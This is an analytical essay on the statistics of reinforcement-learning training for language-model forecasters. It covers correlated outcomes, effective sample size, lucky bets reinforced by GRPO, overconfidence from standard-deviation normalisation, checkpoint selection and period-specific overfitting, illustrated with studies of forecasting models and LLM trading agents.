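For output format, ∇μ is zero and the outcomes don't matter, so a model can learn to end its answer with a probability even from 400 questions about a single election.

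The election's effects cancel out when a model learns the base rate of Yes outcomes, because either winner pushes 200 outcomes towards Yes and 200 towards No. For this purpose, the set is worth slightly more than 400 independent questions. This depends on the even split. If one winner made Yes more likely on 300 questions and the other did so on the remaining 100, the set would be worth only 33 independent questions.

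The belief about the winner is not protected in this way. Changing it raises every forecast that one result would favour and lowers the rest, so every product of a covariance and two sensitivities is positive, and all the noise from the election accumulates in this belief. A dataset can therefore be large enough to teach a model how to answer, and roughly how often policies pass, while containing less evidence about how to handle the election than nine independent questions would provide.

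A real model's parameters do not divide so neatly, and no experiment has measured these sizes for a language model forecaster. One result from AlphaBet is consistent with the idea. Ye and colleagues trained one model on all 3,965 question-date pairs from 1,028 events and another on a single date per event, with the same number of rollouts per training step. On later events, the model trained on several dates per event had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for the single-date model.

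The extra dates added no new outcomes. If surprises on different dates of one event have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier two-date example, the 3,965 pairs are worth roughly 1,460 independent questions, assuming that different events are independent. The improvement was largest for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, at 0.072, and smallest within three days of the close, at 0.017. Part of the improvement may have come from skills that depend little on any one outcome, such as finding and reading evidence while an event is still distant. The comparison can't establish this, because the single-date model would also have trained on each prompt about four times as often over the same number of steps, which may have encouraged memorisation.

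Ye and colleagues also point out that they prove the reward is proper without assuming that outcomes are independent across dates. But the proof concerns averages and puts no limit on the noise.

### Bounds for dependent examples

Learning theory approaches the problem through worst-case guarantees. A generalization bound limits the probability that a rule learned from a sample will do much worse on new cases than the best rule available. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for independent examples, the probability that the expected squared error exceeds the best achievable by ε or more is at most

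N · exp(−nε² / 300M⁴)

Here M is the largest possible error, which is 1 for probabilities, and N is roughly the number of meaningfully different rules the learner could have chosen. Bounds for dependent examples keep this form but replace n with a smaller number.

The older approach divides the examples into independent groups. Wang and colleagues trace it to inequalities by Janson from 2004 and their use by Usunier and colleagues in 2006. Each question is assigned a colour, and questions with a shared cause must have different colours. Each colour then contains only independent questions, and with χ colours, a group has n/χ questions on average. The fractional version allows a question to be split between several colours, which can lower the number of colours needed to χ*. The bound then uses n/χ*.

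Wang and colleagues track which cause each pair of examples shares. They treat each example as a group of objects drawn from a common set. In film ratings, the objects are people, films and cinemas. In forecasting, they would be the shared causes. This gives two other replacements for n. The first is n/ω, where ω is the largest number of questions that depend on any one cause. The second, ν*, is the largest total weight the questions can have if the weights of the questions that depend on any one cause add up to at most 1.

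Three questions are enough to show how the approaches differ. The first depends on an election and an interest-rate decision, the second on that decision and a war, and the third on the war and the election. Every pair shares a cause, so each question needs its own colour.

| Replacement for n | Three questions, three causes | The 600-question set |
|---|---|---|
| n/χ* (colouring) | 1 | 1.5 |
| n/ω (busiest cause) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
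| ν* (unequal weights allowed) | 1.5 | 101 |

The gap can grow without limit. Suppose every pair among n questions shares a cause, but no cause affects more than two questions. Colouring then gives an effective size of 1, while Wang and colleagues get n/2.

Forecasting data only partly satisfies the assumptions behind these results. The objects must be independent of each other, and the outcomes must be independent once the objects' features are fixed. An election can affect the course of a war, so a trainer would have to trace both back to independent causes. The trainer would also need a complete list of which questions depend on which causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in practice, but consider it closer to reality than full independence.

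Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds are loose for this purpose because they depend on whether two questions share a cause but not on how much that cause affects the outcomes. For 1,000 shared-coin questions, every method in the table gives an effective size of 1, compared with 8.9 from the variance calculation. A global shock that slightly affected every question would also reduce the effective size of an entire dataset to 1.

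The constants are a bigger obstacle. To be 95% sure of being within 0.05 of the best achievable Brier score, a trainer would need about 360,000 independent examples by the formula, even with N set to 1. That is more than any of the training sets described above contains, and a language model can learn an enormous number of different rules. Trainers therefore can't use the bounds to certify a forecasting dataset. The bounds do confirm that extra data can make an equally weighted estimate less reliable. Adding one more election question to the set of 600 lowers the guaranteed size from 600/400 to 601/401, a case that Wang and colleagues use to argue for unequal weights.

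### Why ρ is hard to estimate

Using the design effect requires a value for ρ, which a dataset with a single election can't supply. Even several clusters give only a rough estimate.

Suppose a trainer has five large clusters and estimates ρ at 0.1. If the effects of the shared causes are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.04 to 0.48. When clusters are large, the effective sample size is close to the number of clusters divided by ρ, so these five could be worth from 10 to 130 independent questions. With thirty clusters, the interval would narrow to between 0.07 and 0.17.

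Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they randomise whole hospitals or villages instead of patients. They often run a small pilot to estimate ρ before choosing the size of the main trial. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites 2016 simulations by Eldridge and colleagues in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ precisely enough. Statistical corrections for small numbers of clusters help, but they depend on the clusters in the sample.

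A trainer can calculate the effective size over a range of ρ values instead of relying on one estimate. When clusters are small, the choice of ρ hardly matters. The 200 questions in pairs are worth between 100 and 200 independent questions for any ρ from 0 to 1. The effective size of the full 600-question set, with equal weights, varies much more in relative terms.

| Assumed ρ | Effective size of the 600 questions |
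|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 |

The values differ by a factor of almost 20, but even the most favourable is only 7% of the number of questions.

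## Why one lucky bet can be rewarded many times

Under a proper scoring rule, betting lowers a model's expected score, which ought to stop the model from betting. Correlation between questions doesn't weaken this argument, because the expected total score is the sum of the expected scores on each question, whether or not the questions are correlated. A model that bets on one election across 400 questions has the same expected loss as a model that makes 400 unrelated bets.

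But the training data contain only one result of that election. The winner stays the same when a trainer samples more rollouts, repeats the data or adds questions about the same election. In proving that their reward is proper, Ye and colleagues avoid assuming that rerunning a resolved question draws a new outcome.

### Three forecasters and one coin

In the shared-coin example, a hidden fair coin gives every question a 2/3 chance of Yes if it lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. Paleka and colleagues use it to compare three forecasters. One always says 2/3, which amounts to a bet on heads. Another always says 1/3, a bet on tails. The last always says 1/2, the honest probability for anyone who can't see the coin. These are their expected log scores per question:

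| Forecast | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score across heads and tails, but one of the two bets has a higher expected score whichever way the coin lands, leaving the honest forecaster second.

Adding questions makes this worse. The bet on heads beats the honest forecast when more than 58.5% of the answers are Yes, and the bet on tails beats it when fewer than 41.5% are. With a shared coin, the proportion of Yes answers settles near 2/3 or 1/3 as the set grows, so one of the two bets almost always beats the honest forecast. If the questions were unrelated and each had a 50% chance of Yes, the proportion would settle near 1/2 and the honest forecast would almost always win.

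| Number of questions | Chance that the honest forecaster scores best, shared coin | Same chance, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 91% |
| 400 | Under 0.1% | 99.9% |

Paleka and colleagues present this as a problem with contests. A contest rewards finishing first, so a forecaster who wants to win has a reason to bet on one scenario even though doing so lowers their expected score. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest admitted to answering this way. Such a forecaster may even choose a less likely scenario if it would make the remaining questions easier to predict.

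Training rewards the score itself, with no prize for finishing first. Before the coin lands, no policy can raise its expected reward by betting, so the contestant's motive for gambling is missing. But the rollouts contain different guesses about the coin, and after it lands, the update strengthens the guesses that scored well. Training can therefore favour a bet even if nothing in the model aims at winning.

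Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models bet consistently on one scenario, because their answers to related questions are often incoherent. That incoherence would ruin the strategy in a contest, but it doesn't stop training from reinforcing a lucky bet. A policy that assumes a Republican win in some rollouts and a Democratic win in others makes both bets on every question, and the same one earns more reward each time.

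### How GRPO reinforces a bet

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts on one shared-coin question. Two allow for both results of the coin and forecast 0.5. One assumes heads and forecasts 0.7, and one assumes tails and forecasts 0.3. If the answer is Yes, the rewards under the negative Brier score are −0.25 for each forecast of 0.5, −0.09 for the bet on heads and −0.49 for the bet on tails. Subtracting the mean of the four rewards, −0.27, gives the advantages in the second column.

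| Forecast | Advantage if Yes | Advantage if No | Average, coin unknown | Average, coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.22 | +0.18 | −0.02 | −0.087 |
| 0.5 (two rollouts) | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | +0.18 | −0.22 | −0.02 | +0.047 |

Averaged over the coin's two outcomes, each honest forecast gains 0.02 and each bet loses 0.02, as a trainer would want. On any single question, though, the advantage of the 0.7 forecast lands 0.20 above or below its average, which is ten times the 0.02 signal. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent events, so it takes 100 of them to bring the error in this average down to 0.02.

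Questions that share a coin all depend on the same flip. If the coin landed heads, two thirds of the answers are Yes, and the 0.7 forecast gains 0.047 per question, more than twice as much as the honest forecast. Adding questions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards the correct value of −0.02. With 400 questions, a standard error calculated as if they were independent would be about 0.009, so the gain would appear to be five standard errors above zero.

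Only more coins can correct the error. If each coin had hundreds of questions, about 11 coins would reduce it to 0.02. A cause that completely settles every answer counts as a single event. The trainer then needs 100 such causes, which is more than the 60 presidential elections the United States has held.

At first the update still discourages guessing in general, because the two bets together lose 0.04 whatever the answer, and the honest forecasts gain. But the update also makes the losing bet rarer and the winning bet more common. Suppose a later group contains the forecasts 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. After a Yes, each honest forecast loses 0.08 and each bet gains 0.08. After a No, each honest forecast gains 0.12 and each bet loses 0.12. If the coin landed heads, Yes is twice as common as No, so training on the coin's questions now penalises honest forecasts by an average of 0.013 each.

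The same thing can happen when an election makes some policies more likely and others less likely. The rewarded forecasts are high on some questions and low on others, but their reasoning shares an assumption about who wins. Since the update applies to every word of a rollout, each rewarded forecast makes the model more likely to repeat that assumption.

Using each question only once doesn't prevent one lucky bet from being rewarded many times. Turtel and colleagues trained in a single chronological pass because repeating questions led the model to memorise outcomes. But even in a single pass, 400 different questions about one election can still push the policy in the same direction up to 400 times.

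A lucky bet also earns the same reward as good analysis that reached the same number. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced models to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors, which the researchers verified by hand, predicted the correct outcome about as often as attempts without errors. The 150 attempts share only 30 outcomes, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit from sound reasoning. Still, the result fits the expectation that an outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning behind a single forecast.

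### Overconfidence from dividing by the standard deviation

Extreme forecasts after training can have causes other than lucky bets. The original form of GRPO can produce them even when all the questions are independent, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Consider the group with forecasts 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. Without the division by the standard deviation, the 0.7 forecasts gain 0.08 from a Yes and lose 0.12 from a No. The standard deviation is also 0.08 for a Yes and 0.12 for a No, so after the division they gain or lose 1. If the true probability of Yes is 55%, the 0.5 forecasts are closer to the truth. The 0.7 forecasts then lose 0.01 on average without the division, but gain 0.10 with it. Turtel and colleagues similarly explain that overconfidence earns small gains when it is right and large penalties when it is wrong, and that the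 division removes this asymmetry.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own chance of Yes and drew each answer independently. In place of a language model, they used a minimal policy that picked one of 99 probabilities for each category. With the division, the policy ended up forecasting 1% for every category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% for every category above that. Without the division, its forecasts closely matched the true probabilities.

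They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a particular cell trait, and saw the same overconfidence. Two other training methods, which don't divide by the standard deviation, produced well-calibrated forecasts on both tasks.

Their analysis also explains why the forecasts become extreme. Once most of a policy's forecasts are above 0.5, the rewards are more spread out after a No than after a Yes. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalty for a confident wrong forecast. This makes forecasts more confident, which widens the difference between the two spreads and shrinks the penalty further.

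Ye and colleagues extend the result to questions with several possible outcomes. Let qₖ be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has, and σₖ the standard deviation of the policy's rewards when k occurs. In the limit of large groups, the divided update favours reporting

q̃ₖ = [qₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)]

instead of qₖ, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An outcome gets too much weight if the rewards vary little when it occurs. For a policy whose forecasts are evenly spread over 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, an event with a true probability of 60% gets a target of about 69%. The distortion disappears only when all the spreads are equal. With several outcomes it can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one option to another, so overconfidence is not inevitable.

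Three groups have measured how the division affects trained models. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The Brier scores are for questions with two or more options, and the worst possible score is 2.

| Experiment | Measure | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereket and Leskovec, simulation | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
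| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | Forecasts of 0–10% or 90–100% | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Ye and colleagues, trained on the Brier score | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Ye and colleagues, trained on the log score | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Invalid answers account for part of the gap in the table between Ye and colleagues' Brier-score runs. The model trained with the division gave 121 invalid answers out of 3,188, while the model trained without it gave 3. On questions that both models answered validly, the division still made the scores significantly worse. Accuracy, measured by whether the outcome the model rated most likely occurred, did not differ significantly, so the division mostly harms the probabilities rather than the choice of favourite.

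The Polymarket percentages are harder to interpret, since a forecast near 0 or 1 is correct for some questions. But Turtel and colleagues also describe the model giving a probability of exactly 0 to an outcome it called "almost zero" in its reasoning. In their runs, removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish, so they added penalties for this when they trained on the larger set of questions. The resulting model put 13.1% of its forecasts in the extreme ranges.

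Removing the division doesn't stop lucky bets from being rewarded. The advantages in the heads-and-tails table are calculated without it, and the bet on heads still wins when the coin lands heads. The division tends to make a yes/no forecast more confident in the likelier answer, whatever happens afterwards, while a lucky bet moves forecasts towards what happened, even if that was the less likely result. More independent events would fix the problem of lucky bets but not the effect of the division, as the simulation with 10,000 separately drawn answers shows.

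### An experiment with coin-flipped answers

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy tested how much random outcomes interfere with learning. The experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, restricted to those with answers between 25 and 75. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on these problems in one of three ways:

- With true answers, its reward depended on how close it came to the correct number.
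- With coin-flipped answers, the software treated the correct number as a percentage. For a problem with the answer 60, it recorded 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, and it scored the model against that record.
- With format rewards only, the model earned a reward for laying out its answer properly, and the number made no difference.

The arithmetic was the same in all three versions. In the coin-flipped version, a model that correctly answered 60 would score worse than one that wrongly answered 70 whenever the recorded outcome was 100.

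After 512 problems, the model trained on coin flips gave the exact answer about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. The model trained on true answers scored 75%, and the one rewarded only for format scored about 67.5%. Levy concludes that the noise was harmful in most cases. The evidence for harm is thin, because the coin-flip model was only one standard deviation below the format-only model, and the two comparison figures appear to come from a single run each. The ten-point gap between the coin-flip and true-answer models is much more convincing. Even with 512 independent outcomes, the coin-flip model gained little or nothing from rewards for accuracy.

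Luck in the coin flips was also enough to change the experiment's apparent conclusion. Levy's first two runs used different random flips for the same problems. The coin-flipped model finished close to the true-answer model in one run and close to the format-only model in the other.

Levy flipped a separate coin for every problem, so the experiment doesn't test shared causes. It shows how damaging outcome noise can be in a set of this size even when the outcomes are uncorrelated. If the 512 outcomes had been as correlated as in the shared-coin example, they would have been worth about nine independent ones.

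In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that these runs used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation and that this weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. The division would tend to push answers towards 0 or 100 and away from the exact number, so it may explain some of the shortfall.

Noise can also produce cautious forecasts. Levy also trained models on real resolved questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, and they ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes and got better results by training on market prices instead.

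No experiment described here directly demonstrates the lucky-bet effect in a trained language model. The case for it rests on the mathematics of the rewards and updates, and on evidence that ordinary outcome noise can derail training. A small change to Levy's set-up would test it directly. A hidden coin flip would shift the chances of all the recorded outcomes up for heads or down for tails, and the researcher would train some models after heads and others after tails. If the effect is real, models trained after heads should give answers that are too high on new problems, and models trained after tails answers that are too low.

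### Picking the luckiest run

Luck can also influence which version of the model trainers keep. Trainers save checkpoints, copies of the model at different points in training, and often run the training several times with different settings. They usually keep the version that scores best on a validation set of questions left out of training. Only the top score matters in this choice, even if the training reward did not depend on ranking first.

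Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied the equivalent problem among human forecasters. Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus that pay only the top few places give people a reason to distort their probabilities, and can fail to identify the best forecasters. They also note that Good Judgment recruits its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of participants on its public platform. A trainer who keeps only the top-scoring checkpoint favours risky forecasts just as much, even though the checkpoints aren't trying to be recruited.

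Suppose three checkpoints behave like the three forecasters in the shared-coin example. The trainer will pick the honest checkpoint 4% of the time with 100 validation questions that depend on one coin, and 91% of the time with 100 unrelated questions that each have a 50% chance of Yes.

The reward for a lucky bet can be as large as the benefit of training. In the shared-coin example, if the coin lands heads, a model that always says 2/3 has an expected Brier score of 0.222, an apparent improvement of 0.028 over an honest model's 0.25. Turtel and colleagues improved their model's Brier score by 0.025, from 0.215 to 0.190, by training it and combining several forecasts. If only half the questions in a validation set shared the coin, they would still give the lucky model an apparent lead of 0.014, enough to reorder checkpoints of similar quality.

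Validating on different events only partly prevents a lucky bet from being rewarded again. Ye and colleagues chose their checkpoints on 80 events that closed in January or February 2026, none of which appeared in the training data. But the forecast dates in the training data also ran until the end of February. A political or market development in those two months could therefore have made the same bet succeed both in training and in checkpoint selection. Their final test is better protected because its events closed between March and May.

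Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't reveal this kind of luck either. The seeds change the model's rollouts but not the resolved questions, so every run can learn the same bet, and the runs may agree closely and all be wrong. Levy's runs could show how much the outcomes mattered because the outcomes were simulated and each new seed redrew them.

With real events, the nearest substitute is a set of validation periods that don't share their main causes. Paleka and colleagues recommend evaluating forecasters on several separate periods and stress that the forecast dates have to move with the resolution dates. If a model answers every question as of September 2024, questions that resolve in early 2025 and late 2025 still share the 2024 election as a cause.

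## Learning the period instead of learning to forecast

Period-specific overfitting means learning what happened, or what tended to happen, in the training period instead of how to forecast. A model can memorise outcomes, such as who won the 2024 election, and use them to answer other questions about the same months. It can also learn tendencies, such as rising share prices or a high rate of No answers, which help it until conditions change. Either way, the training reward goes up without the model getting better at weighing evidence.

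### Outcomes stored in the weights

Trainers keep later news out of the prompt, but it can still reach the model through its weights. Suppose the policy answers "Who will win the 2024 election?" as of September 2024, and the update strengthens the rollouts that named the eventual winner. Another question, also as of September 2024, then asks whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Every article in the prompt dates from before the election, but the policy is now more likely to assume the right winner. It can therefore do better on the student loan question without reading the articles any more carefully. This differs from a lucky bet because an earlier update has already taught the policy the result.

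Paleka and colleagues describe this as a general problem with training on past events. If a trainer updates a model on events e₁ to eₙ in some order, the model's parameters already contain information about the first i events when it forecasts event i + 1. Its forecast no longer shows what it could have predicted from its original cutoff date. In their example, a question about who will win the election comes before one about who will win the primaries. The winner of the election almost certainly won a primary, so training on the election result reveals much of the answer to the second question.

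The policy's only training signal is which of its own rollouts scored better. For a yes/no question, that is enough to teach it the outcome, because higher forecasts score better only when the answer is Yes. For an open question, at least one rollout has to give the correct answer before an update can reinforce it. A single update usually moves a forecast only slightly, so how well the policy memorizes a result depends on how often training returns to it, either by repeating a question or by asking many questions whose answers depend on the same cause.

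Lee and colleagues argue that memorised outcomes also prevent training from improving a model's ability to search for evidence and reason about it, because the model has little need to do either. They are writing about facts learned before forecasting training began, but facts learned during it should have the same effect.

### One pass in date order

Turtel and colleagues train in a single chronological pass because, as they put it, a model "learns the future" on any pass after the first. In a second pass, the model would be forecasting the first week's questions after it had already trained on outcomes from the whole period, including the final week.

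It is unclear how much damage repetition does. One of the methods they compared, Direct Preference Optimization, made four passes over the data, but it differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of repetition. The AlphaBet training procedure samples question-date pairs and has no step that sorts them by date. With its published settings, a full run of 120 steps would use each pair about two or four times, depending on whether a step means one weight update or one round of sampling. Each event's outcome would come up about four times as often as each pair, since the average event has almost four forecast dates. Even so, Ye and colleagues report that training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on events that closed after the training period. Repetition evidently doesn't prevent a model from improving on new events, but neither result comes from comparing one pass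 with several under otherwise equal conditions.

Sorting questions by date makes some memorised outcomes harmless. A model forecasting as of December 2024 should have the result of the November election, because any forecaster at the time would have known it. But each question has both a forecast date and a resolution date, and sorting by either one can leak information.

| Order of training | What the policy learns too early |
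|---|---|
| By resolution date | It trains on November's election result before answering a September question that resolves in December |
| By forecast date, with immediate rewards | It trains on the December outcome of a September question before answering an October question |
| By forecast date, with each reward held back until the resolution date | Nothing, but the stored rollouts come from an older version of the policy |

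Paleka and colleagues warn that sorting events by date teaches a model to predict only over short horizons. The table shows a likely reason. If every question resolves within a day, little can leak and the stored rollouts are almost current. The live system of Han and colleagues works this way, collecting answers one evening and outcomes the next. For a question about the end of the following year, the trainer must accept either a year of leaked outcomes or rollouts from a model that is a year of updates old. Long-range questions therefore fit badly into a clean chronological pass, even though forecasts are often most useful for them.

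### Why the questions come from a few months

Training on a long stretch of history would make both kinds of overfitting less likely, but the model has already learned most of history. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested this recall in GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of February 2026, by asking it how individual stocks moved over 20-day windows in 2022 without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. A policy trained on questions from 2022 could get much of its reward from this kind of recall.

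Training questions therefore have to come from after the knowledge cutoff, the date the model's original training data end. Lee and colleagues point out that a trainer could start from an older model, which leaves a longer period after the cutoff to draw questions from. But older models are weaker and lack recent background knowledge that helps with new questions.

Published cutoffs are also unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They acknowledge that the press was already discussing a possible visit in October, so the model might have guessed the date. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release, since its weights can't contain anything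 later.

Ye and colleagues started their forecast dates on 1 August 2025, based on the release of their base model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 28 July. Their training data end in February 2026 and their test events in May, so they had ten months for training, validation and testing combined. Some conditions last longer than that, including most economic expansions and every full presidential term.

### Tendencies that reverse

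Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict many economic indicators during a boom. Such a model may do badly in a downturn, even if it hasn't memorised any outcomes.

A simple calculation shows how much a reversal can cost. Take a set of yes/no questions for which 50% would be the right forecast over many periods. During the training months, Yes has a probability of ½ + d. A policy that learns to forecast ½ + d improves its expected Brier score by d² compared with a constant forecast of 50%. If the tendency reverses and the probability of Yes falls to ½ − d, the expected score of that forecast becomes

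(2d)² + ¼ − d² = ¼ + 3d²

while a forecast of 50% still scores ¼. The reversal costs three times what the policy gained. If 60% of questions about share prices resolve Yes in a rally and 40% in a decline, the policy gains 0.01 during the rally and loses 0.03 afterwards. By comparison, the best model of Turtel and colleagues improved on its base model by 0.025 in total.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, divides recent Chinese stock market history into ten windows of about 43 trading days. The main index fell 6.5% in the window from late May to late July 2024 and rose 24.3% in the one from early September to mid-November. A model trained on questions from the summer would have learned to predict falling prices just before a large rise.

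Some tendencies are worth learning because they last. For example, questions about dramatic changes usually resolve No, and a forecaster who knows this has an advantage in most years. But a trainer with seven months of data can't reliably separate these lasting base rates from temporary ones, and training rewards both in the same way.

Other tendencies come from the date the dataset was assembled. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. It could only be in the set if the answer was Yes, because it could not resolve No until 2036. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in the set resolved early in this way. A policy trained on enough of these questions could learn that distant deadlines mean Yes, and would then be badly overconfident on new questions. Turtel and colleagues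 guarded against this in their test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed by the time they built it.

### How trading agents did in different markets

The best measurements of this problem come from trading, because share prices provide decades of outcomes. An LLM trading agent uses a language model to decide what to buy or sell based on prices and news. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two such agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* Developers had reported good results for agents like these over short periods, typically three months to two years. FinMem's developers tested it on five stocks over six months.

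Li and colleagues first ran both agents from October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which earlier work had found them effective. They then extended the test to 2004–2024, starting later for stocks whose data didn't go back that far. The table shows Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free rate by the volatility of returns, so higher is better. The six-month figures are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

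| Stock | Strategy | Six months | Up to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Buy and hold | −0.34 | 0.63 |
| Tesla | FinMem | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Tesla | FinAgent | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Netflix | Buy and hold | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Netflix | FinMem | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| Netflix | FinAgent | 0.49 | −0.51 |

Over six months, FinMem beat holding Tesla shares by 1.27. Over the longer period, its advantage was 0.01, and FinAgent's large lead became a small deficit. On Netflix, FinMem went from a lead of 0.38 to a deficit of 0.33. The agents also did poorly when the researchers replaced famous companies with five stocks picked at random for each test window, 91 in total. Buying and holding these stocks had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Li and colleagues found that the agents were too cautious when prices rose and took too much risk when prices fell.

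Nobody trained these agents on those six months. Their apparent skill came partly from the choice of which months and stocks to report, which most closely resembles choosing a checkpoint on a short validation period. Memory of past prices probably doesn't explain the decline. Wang observes that models have read about the years in the longer test, which should have helped the agents.

Wang's own benchmark shows why results from one market are such weak evidence about another. It covers a rally in 2026, the slow decline of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In the median of 91 runs by six models, 78% of the return came from exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the part of the return that such exposure doesn't explain.

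An agent with no skill that keeps 80% of its money in a fund tracking the S&P 500 would have gained about 10% in Wang's 2026 period and lost about 15% in 2022, ignoring interest on its cash. Training on the 2026 returns would reward the agent for holding more shares, and training on the 2022 returns would reward it for holding fewer. The share of money an agent holds in stocks seems easy to change. When Wang added one rule to the prompt, to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, a GPT-5.6 Luna agent's share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points.

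*LiveTradeBench* (2025) makes a related comparison of models' live trading in two markets. GPT-4.1 had the highest return in stocks, at over 6%, but lost more than 30% on Polymarket. Across models, Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. This is weaker evidence about periods, since stocks and prediction markets differ in many other ways.

These studies show that good results in one period often disappear in others, and that much of what these agents earn comes from exposure to the market. The way the reward works implies that outcome-based training would reinforce this exposure, but the effect has not been measured. The direct test would be to train the same language model once on a rising market and once on a falling one, which none of these studies does.

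### Later holdouts, purging and embargoes

A random split between training and test questions hides both kinds of overfitting. It puts questions about the same election in both sets, so a model that memorised the winner also does well on the test. Turtel and colleagues instead required every test question to have a forecast date after the last resolution in the training set. The training outcomes can then help on the test only through information that was already public by the forecast date.

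The financial researcher Marcos López de Prado popularised two related precautions for testing trading strategies. Purging removes any training example whose outcome window overlaps with the test period. An embargo removes further examples close to the test period, because the effects of an event can outlast the event itself. For forecasting questions, let the test run from its first forecast date F to its last resolution date R, and let g be the length of the embargo. A training question with forecast date f and resolution date r stays in only if

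r < F − g or f > R + g.

López de Prado allows training on data from after the test period, subject to an embargo, so that every period can serve as a test in turn. Such data are riskier for language models. A training question from June may come with news articles that mention who won an election in the test period, and the policy may repeat that fact in a rollout that earns a high reward. A short embargo doesn't prevent this, so it is safer to train only on questions that resolved before the test began.

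Purging disproportionately removes long-range questions. Suppose the training data run from August to February and the test starts in March. Questions that take a week to resolve can have forecast dates on about 97% of the days in the training period. Questions that take 90 days can only have forecast dates through the end of November, or 58% of the days. Lengthening the embargo by a month would reduce that 58% to about 43%.

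A later holdout also misses some problems, because market conditions may continue from the training period into the test period. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different forecast dates, which would help only if conditions differ between them.

Errors in the dates of news articles can affect both training and test data. Wang tested a simple rule that trades on headlines about company earnings. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because it used headlines that came out after the market had closed. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade. A policy trained on misdated news would learn to exploit the error, and it would also score well on a later holdout with the same error.

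Training can also update a model's knowledge. A model trained on outcomes up to February has more recent information than its base model, and that information could help in March and be useless a year later. One way to check for this is to test both models on the same questions without any evidence, so that their answers depend on their weights. Ye and colleagues did this with their test events. Without articles, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.765 and the base model 0.801. When both were given the articles that the base model had found, the trained model scored 0.642 and the base model 0.702.

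More than half of the improvement in turning evidence into probabilities therefore remained when the models had no evidence. This part could come from better calibration and lasting base rates, or from tendencies and facts specific to the preceding months. Retesting the same two models on much later events would help separate these explanations, because an advantage that depends on recent conditions should shrink.

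Another result is harder to attribute to the training period. Ye and colleagues took the articles that each model had found and gave them to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training. Both forecast better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 and 0.012. The trained model had evidently become slightly better at finding useful evidence.

### Choosing a checkpoint on 80 events

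Ye and colleagues used their 80 validation events to choose both AlphaBet's training settings and its checkpoint. These events closed in the last two months of the training period, so both choices could reflect something specific to that winter.

Eighty events also give a noisy comparison. On the 230 test events, the 95% interval for the chosen model's Brier score runs from 0.574 to 0.677, or about 0.05 on either side. If validation events vary as much as test events, the interval for 80 events would extend about 0.09 on either side, almost as much as the improvement from training. Comparing checkpoints on the same questions removes some of this noise, because the checkpoints make many of the same errors, but not the noise that arises when their forecasts favor different outcomes of a shared cause.

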